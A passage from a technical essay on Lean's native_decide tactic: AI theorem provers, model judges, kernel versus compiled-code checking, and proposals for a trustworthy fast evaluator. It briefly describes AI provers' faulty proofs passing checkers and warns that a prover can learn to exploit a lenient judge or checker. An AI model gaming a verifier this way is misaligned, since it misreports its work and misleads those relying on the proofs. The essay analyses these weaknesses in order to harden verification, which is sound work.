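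GasStationManager tried a simple version with OpenAI's o3 and Claude Opus 4. Both saw that the `apply?` line in DeepSeek's proof left its goal unproved. But both also rejected a different DeepSeek proof that had passed the proof checkers, because they couldn't follow its chain of tactics. When he asked them only whether each intermediate claim was true, they confirmed the outlines of both proofs. That test is too loose for the `apply?` proof, because they approved a step whose Lean version was false. o3 also explained that one of Kimina's native_decide calls computed the size of a small set, which reassured him.

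Today's models would presumably do much better. A model judge seems more useful for flagging suspicious proofs than for setting the reward, because a prover can learn to exploit a lenient judge just as it can exploit a lenient checker.

### Which compiler bugs to fix first

Developers who keep native_decide in the reward depend on the people who repair Lean's compiler. Cameron Zwarich plans to start with the bugs that training is likely to hit. In the illustration, these are the flaws with the highest p, where each repair helps most.

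The order can't stay fixed, however, because p depends on the model and its stage of training. A sequence of steps that looks like deliberate sabotage in 2025 may be one that a stronger prover tries in its ordinary work.

Fixes to Lean also help only if prover developers install them. DeepSeek evaluated its prover in April 2025 with Lean 4.9, a version from the previous July. Lean's developers had already fixed the `apply?` bug in newer versions by the time outsiders found DeepSeek's three faulty proofs. In December 2025, a user was still asking whether Goedel-Prover-V2 would support recent versions of Lean.

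## What it costs to do without native_decide

A rule against native_decide has no drawback if people can prove the same theorems without it, and for the small computations in competition proofs, they apparently can. The kernel also checked some of the largest computations of 2026, but only after researchers had reorganized them or found a shorter argument, and several projects kept the compiled code.

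### Small computations

The best evidence on small computations comes from ReplaceNativeDecide, an agent that GasStationManager announced in December 2025. It runs inside Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. The user picks one native_decide call in a file, and the agent tries to write an explicit proof of the same goal. If other methods fail, it is supposed to work out the steps the program would take and then prove them in Lean. GasStationManager tried the agent on Aristotle's olympiad proofs and a few of Kimina's published miniF2F proofs. All the attempts eventually succeeded, though some took longer than others.

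This was a small test, and GasStationManager didn't report the resources it used. But nearly all of Harmonic's native_decide calls couldn't be replaced with decide, so the agent had to find different proofs. Its success suggests that Harmonic's solutions to problems 3 and 4 could have met Joseph Myers's strict standard with some extra work. It doesn't show that Aristotle could have done that work in July, because a different AI did it five months later.

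In the same thread, Kim Morrison looked forward to new automation in 2026 that would be more convenient than an agent and would prove such base cases efficiently in the kernel, so that people could "wean the AIs off native_decide". Jason Rute had suggested such a tactic in Voss's thread that May. Rute called it super_norm_num, after Mathlib's arithmetic tactic norm_num, and thought it could start with a few common cases and grow. Mario Carneiro agreed that a version limited to pure computation would be very useful.

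Even if this automation has arrived, people still have to work around the kernel's limits. *PastaLean* (October 2026) describes a translator from Python to Lean that produces certificates, data that Lean can check to confirm a result. Both decide and a direct proof by computation got stuck on well-founded recursion. The developers instead used Lean's simplifier to rewrite with each function's equation lemmas, which are theorems for unfolding the function. This gave an ordinary kernel-checked proof. But part of the check used string hashing and hash-map lookups, which the kernel can't evaluate. The developers left that part to a separate program, so their Lean theorem covers the certificate but not its connection to the Python code.

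Ramos and Soria (2026) kept native_decide because of the same kind of obstacle in *From Rules to Nash Equilibria*, which uses tournament results to work out which decks Pokémon card game players should choose. Of its 2,627 theorems, 145 use native_decide, including those about a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies from which neither player can gain by switching alone. These theorems use only a 14-by-14 table of win rates, but the programs go through it with a library function, Fin.foldl, that the kernel doesn't evaluate efficiently, so decide failed or timed out. Ramos and Soria could have rewritten the programs with simpler recursion, but they called full kernel checking "tractable but costly". Much of the extra work is programming, and an AI agent could now probably do a good part of it.

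Ramos and Soria also had little to gain from avoiding native_decide, because the data gave far more reason than the compiler to doubt which decks belong in the equilibrium. Of the 14 errors that Lean caught during development, 11 were incorrectly copied win rates. When they varied the win rates within their statistical uncertainty, only 2.1% of 10,000 trials gave exactly the same set of equilibrium decks.

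### Splitting a large computation for the kernel

The Erdős-Mollin-Walsh project shows how to get a much larger computation through the kernel. A single decide call settled the numbers below 10⁸ in 12.6 seconds but never finished for 10⁹, because the kernel keeps all the expressions it builds during a check and ran short of memory. *A Kernel-Certified Verification of the Erdős-Mollin-Walsh Conjecture below 10^14* describes how the project split the work:

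1. **Shrink the search.** Suppose n, n + 1 and n + 2 are all powerful. If n were even, either n or n + 2 would be divisible by 2 but not by 4, and so not powerful. So n is odd, and it is enough to find pairs of odd powerful numbers that differ by 2.
2. **Write a program that the kernel can run.** Every odd powerful number has the form a²b³ with a and b odd, so the program lists them by going through values of a and b. It avoids well-founded recursion by giving each loop a counter, known as fuel, that goes down by one on every pass.
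3. **Prove once that the program misses nothing.** A general theorem states that if the check succeeds on an interval, every pair that starts there is on the expected list.
4. **Run the check on each interval separately.** The project uses 3,204 intervals and gives each its own process, so the kernel starts with fresh memory.
5. **Check that the intervals fit together.** They have to cover every number up to 10¹⁴. Each search also looks two numbers past the end of its interval, so a pair can't slip through at a boundary.

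The first of the 3,204 certificates is just this, with the names slightly shortened:

```lean
theorem chunk_0000 :
    checkChunkT 1 10310522 2500 bTable1e14 [25, 70225] = true := by
  decide +kernel
```

It states that the program lists 2,500 odd powerful numbers in the interval from 1 to 10,310,522 and finds two pairs, one starting at 25 and the other at 70,225. bTable1e14 is a table of possible values of b used for every interval. An independent Python program calculated the expected numbers, so each successful check also shows that the two programs agree.

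The 3,204 checks took about 30 CPU-hours. Each took at most 61 seconds and 6.9 gigabytes of memory. An earlier proof, which went only up to 10¹², took 16 CPU-hours for 320 checks because it recalculated the values of b for every interval. With a shared table, the same checks took 40 minutes.

Thirty CPU-hours is reasonable for a research result, but conventional programs can search much further. Donovan Johnson's 2011 search covered every number below 10²², a range 100 million times as long. His program was not written in Lean and its method is undocumented, so the comparison doesn't measure what native_decide would have achieved. But it shows how much range people may have to give up to get a result that the kernel has checked.

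### The same checks run both ways

Direct comparisons of the kernel with compiled code are more useful, and three projects have published some. *Formal Foundations and Proof-Carrying Certificates for q-ary Covering Codes in Lean 4* (2026) describes a library in which one setting switches its proofs between decide and native_decide. Some of these proofs concern the football pool problem, which is to find the smallest number of forecasts that guarantees at least one has no more than one mistake. For eight matches with three possible results each, 486 forecasts are enough.

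*Composing SAT and Algebraic Certificates in Lean for End-to-End Circuit Verification* (Kaufmann and Saccomani, 2026) verifies circuits that multiply binary numbers. *count-catcher* (Fichte and Szeider, 2026) presents a tool that proves how many solutions a logical formula has. One of its examples counts the ways to cover a board with dominoes.

| Computation | In the kernel | With compiled code |
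|---|---|---|
| Covering codes: small upper bounds | 99.5 minutes, 58.7 GiB | 24.0 seconds, 3.8 GiB |
| Covering codes: small lower bounds | 103.1 seconds, 7.5 GiB | 57.1 seconds, 3.6 GiB |
| Covering codes: football pools | 77.1 minutes, 357 GiB | 37.7 seconds, 3.8 GiB |
| Dominoes on a 4 × 4 board | 24 seconds | 0.016 seconds |
| Multiplier for 2-bit numbers | Over 40 GB, unfinished | At most 0.2 seconds |

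The covering-code figures probably overstate the kernel's share, because ordinary decide evaluates each procedure twice. Even so, 357 GiB is a lot of memory for a file whose three codes together must cover only 9,477 combinations of results. The library uses decide by default and offers native_decide for everyday development. This seems sensible, since developers may check a file many times before publishing it.

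Kaufmann and Saccomani had less choice, because even after they rewrote their checker with fuel, the kernel could check only a circuit that multiplies two single bits. With native_decide, Lean checked all 192 of their 64-bit multiplier designs, each in under seven minutes. Without compiled code, they would have had no theorem about a circuit of practical size unless they had found a very different way to organize the proof.

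People can also decide case by case whether to use native_decide. *A Lean 4 Framework for the Radii Polynomial Method* (2026) is about a way to prove that an exact solution lies near an approximate one. The kernel checks an algebraic identity in a simple one-variable example, while native_decide checks the corresponding identity for the Lorenz system, a well-known chaotic model.

### Why some large projects keep compiled code

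Fichte and Szeider's most ambitious count was of Latin squares of order 8. These are 8 × 8 grids in which each of eight symbols appears once in every row and column, and there are about 1.09 × 10²⁰ of them. They split the problem into 737 smaller counts, but the certificates still totaled 7.9 terabytes, and the largest piece was 32.7 gigabytes. Lean took 90 hours to process them with compiled code.

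The kernel's running time might be manageable here, but its memory use is a harder problem. The kernel was 1,500 times slower on the 4 × 4 domino board, and at that rate the Latin squares would take about 15 years on one processor, which a large cluster could finish in days. But even a 6 × 6 domino board took the kernel past 64 gigabytes of memory. Splitting the work further is also harder than in the Erdős-Mollin-Walsh project, where the intervals of numbers were independent, because each step in a SAT solver's certificate can depend on many earlier ones.

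For results like these, the realistic alternative to native_decide is often an unverified program. Fichte and Szeider tested one such program, a checker written in C, and it reported a wrong count for 7 of 91 certificates. Their own checker has a Lean proof that its answers are right if it runs as defined, so a reader has to trust only that it ran that way. I think this makes a native_decide theorem valuable, even to someone who wouldn't call it a formal proof.

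*Resolvent Components of Completely Normal Elements and the Morgan-Mullen Conjecture* (Hellwig, 2026) uses the same approach to prove a conjecture about finite fields that Morgan and Mullen made in 1996. The conjecture is that every extension of a finite field contains an element whose powers give every nonzero element and which also generates a convenient kind of basis over every field in between. Twenty-five checkers do the large calculations outside the kernel. The kernel checks the proofs that these checkers are correct, as well as some smaller calculations.

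Even without compiled code, Hellwig's formal proof would still have gaps, because it takes two published results as axioms. One of them covers every case where the extension's degree is at most the size of the smaller field. The proof also uses the axiom Lean.ofReduceBool directly instead of native_decide. It runs on Lean 4.34.1, and Hellwig would have to change it before moving to 4.35.0, which no longer has Lean.ofReduceBool.

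One result has now been proved both with and without `native_decide`. In 1976 Laderman found a way to multiply two 3 × 3 matrices with 23 multiplications. *The rank of 3x3 matrix multiplication over F2 is 23* (Tomar, 2026) proved that no method of this type can use fewer when the arithmetic is modulo 2. The first formal proof took about 478,000 vCPU-hours (hours on one virtual processor) and ran compiled code 4,381,047 times. Each run added an axiom, so `#print axioms` fully discloses the dependence on the compiler, but its list of more than four million axioms is too long for anyone to read.

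Compiled checks were between 100 and 1,000 times faster than the kernel, so repeating them all unchanged in the kernel could have taken tens of millions of hours. For the second proof, Tomar changed the mathematics, replacing one search of 7.4 × 10¹¹ nodes with a lemma that has a short proof and a theorem that needs only a tenth as much searching. The kernel evaluates every check in the new version, and the final theorem depends only on the three standard axioms. The stricter standard led to a better argument and a safer proof, but it required a second large project.

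Using compiled code on this scale carries its own risk, because Lean finds a precompiled checker by name and doesn't test whether the compiled version matches the current definition. When Tomar changed the definition of a toy checker, the old compiled version gave a proof of False that Lean accepted. To guard against this, Tomar recorded a digital fingerprint of the compiled code for each batch of checks. Tomar also reran 382 batches with Lean's interpreter, which was 45 to 200 times slower, and got identical results. Fichte and Szeider mention the same gap in their trusted base.

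### Proposals for a fast evaluator that people can trust

Lean users have suggested several ways to get the speed of compiled code while trusting less. In May 2025, Rute listed four: removing the known exploits from native_decide, using it only for drafts, building super_norm_num, and making the kernel faster. Drafting with native_decide is already common, and developers are still fixing exploits as people find them. The other proposals would change how Lean runs or records a computation.

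#### Forbidding overrides

In February 2025 Meiburg proposed an option that would make native_decide fail if the compiled program used any function marked implemented_by or extern. It would still allow csimp, and a different axiom would identify these safer runs. Eric Wieser objected that Lean couldn't even add natural numbers under this rule. Meiburg then considered allowing extern, but Wieser replied that people could use it to get around a ban on implemented_by, and later added that csimp was unsafe too. Shreyas Srinivas doubted that the change would persuade anyone and thought native_decide might lose much of its speed.

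Meiburg concluded that he wanted a way to trust Lean's compiler and core library but none of his own code. Hellwig's project comes close to this. On every update, a script checks that none of the project's own functions used by the 25 checkers is marked implemented_by or extern. Lean apparently still had no built-in option for this in October 2026, since Hellwig wrote a separate script. Such an option would not protect against faults in the core library, such as the one in the string function that Trail of Bits exploited.

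#### Reporting every override

Carneiro preferred his list to a ban. It would show the overrides behind each native run, except the familiar ones for natural numbers. An outside tool can't reconstruct the list afterwards, so he suggested that the compiler record the csimp theorems as it uses them, much as `simp?` reports which theorems the simplifier used. In March 2025 Morrison thought the problem with csimp looked fixable but gave it low priority. The native axioms introduced a year later don't include such a list.

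#### A separate engine

Henrik Böving favoured a separate engine for native computation. Srinivas had earlier raised the idea of a second kernel that would be faster and less trusted but wouldn't include the whole compiler. Before people can trust such an engine, someone has to specify exactly what its answers prove. Mirek Olšák knew of no such specification for native_decide.

Limiting the engine to pure functions, which don't read files or clocks, would help. Carneiro said in May 2025 that he knew of no obvious counterexample to the soundness of that part of the language, apart from those already mentioned. But the string function is pure and still turned out to be wrong. In October 2026 Tomar's first proof and Hellwig's still had to trust Lean's ordinary compiler, so a separate engine was evidently not yet an option for such work.

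#### A verified compiler

Alfredo Moreira-Rosa suggested a way around Böving's objection that developers would have to repair a verified compiler's proofs after every change. If someone had proved the compiler correct, Lean could turn each run into an ordinary proof term, and later changes to the compiler wouldn't affect that term. Weiyi Wang expected the term to be huge, and Olšák pointed out that its size would eliminate the speed advantage that makes native_decide worth using.

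Carneiro thought that trustworthy executables needed something like CakeML, a compiler that has been proved correct, and said, "That's not in lean's future". The idea can work, though. Fichte and Szeider describe a checker built with CakeML and verified down to machine code. Its results become theorems in HOL4, another proof assistant. But the checker has to list every solution, so it couldn't count the Latin squares. Lean now has verified kernels, but its compiler remains unverified.

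#### A faster kernel

Rute wanted developers to use lean4lean to prove each speed improvement safe before adding it to the kernel. The precaution is reasonable, because Carneiro counted two soundness bugs already caused by the kernel's growing set of built-in shortcuts. But the shortcuts are hard to give up. If a user defined a copy of the natural numbers, the kernel wouldn't recognize it or apply the shortcuts, so it would count in ones, which Carneiro said would be extremely slow.

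Con-leche is verified and faster than the official kernel, but the shared table in the Erdős-Mollin-Walsh project saved far more time than con-leche does, without any change to Lean.
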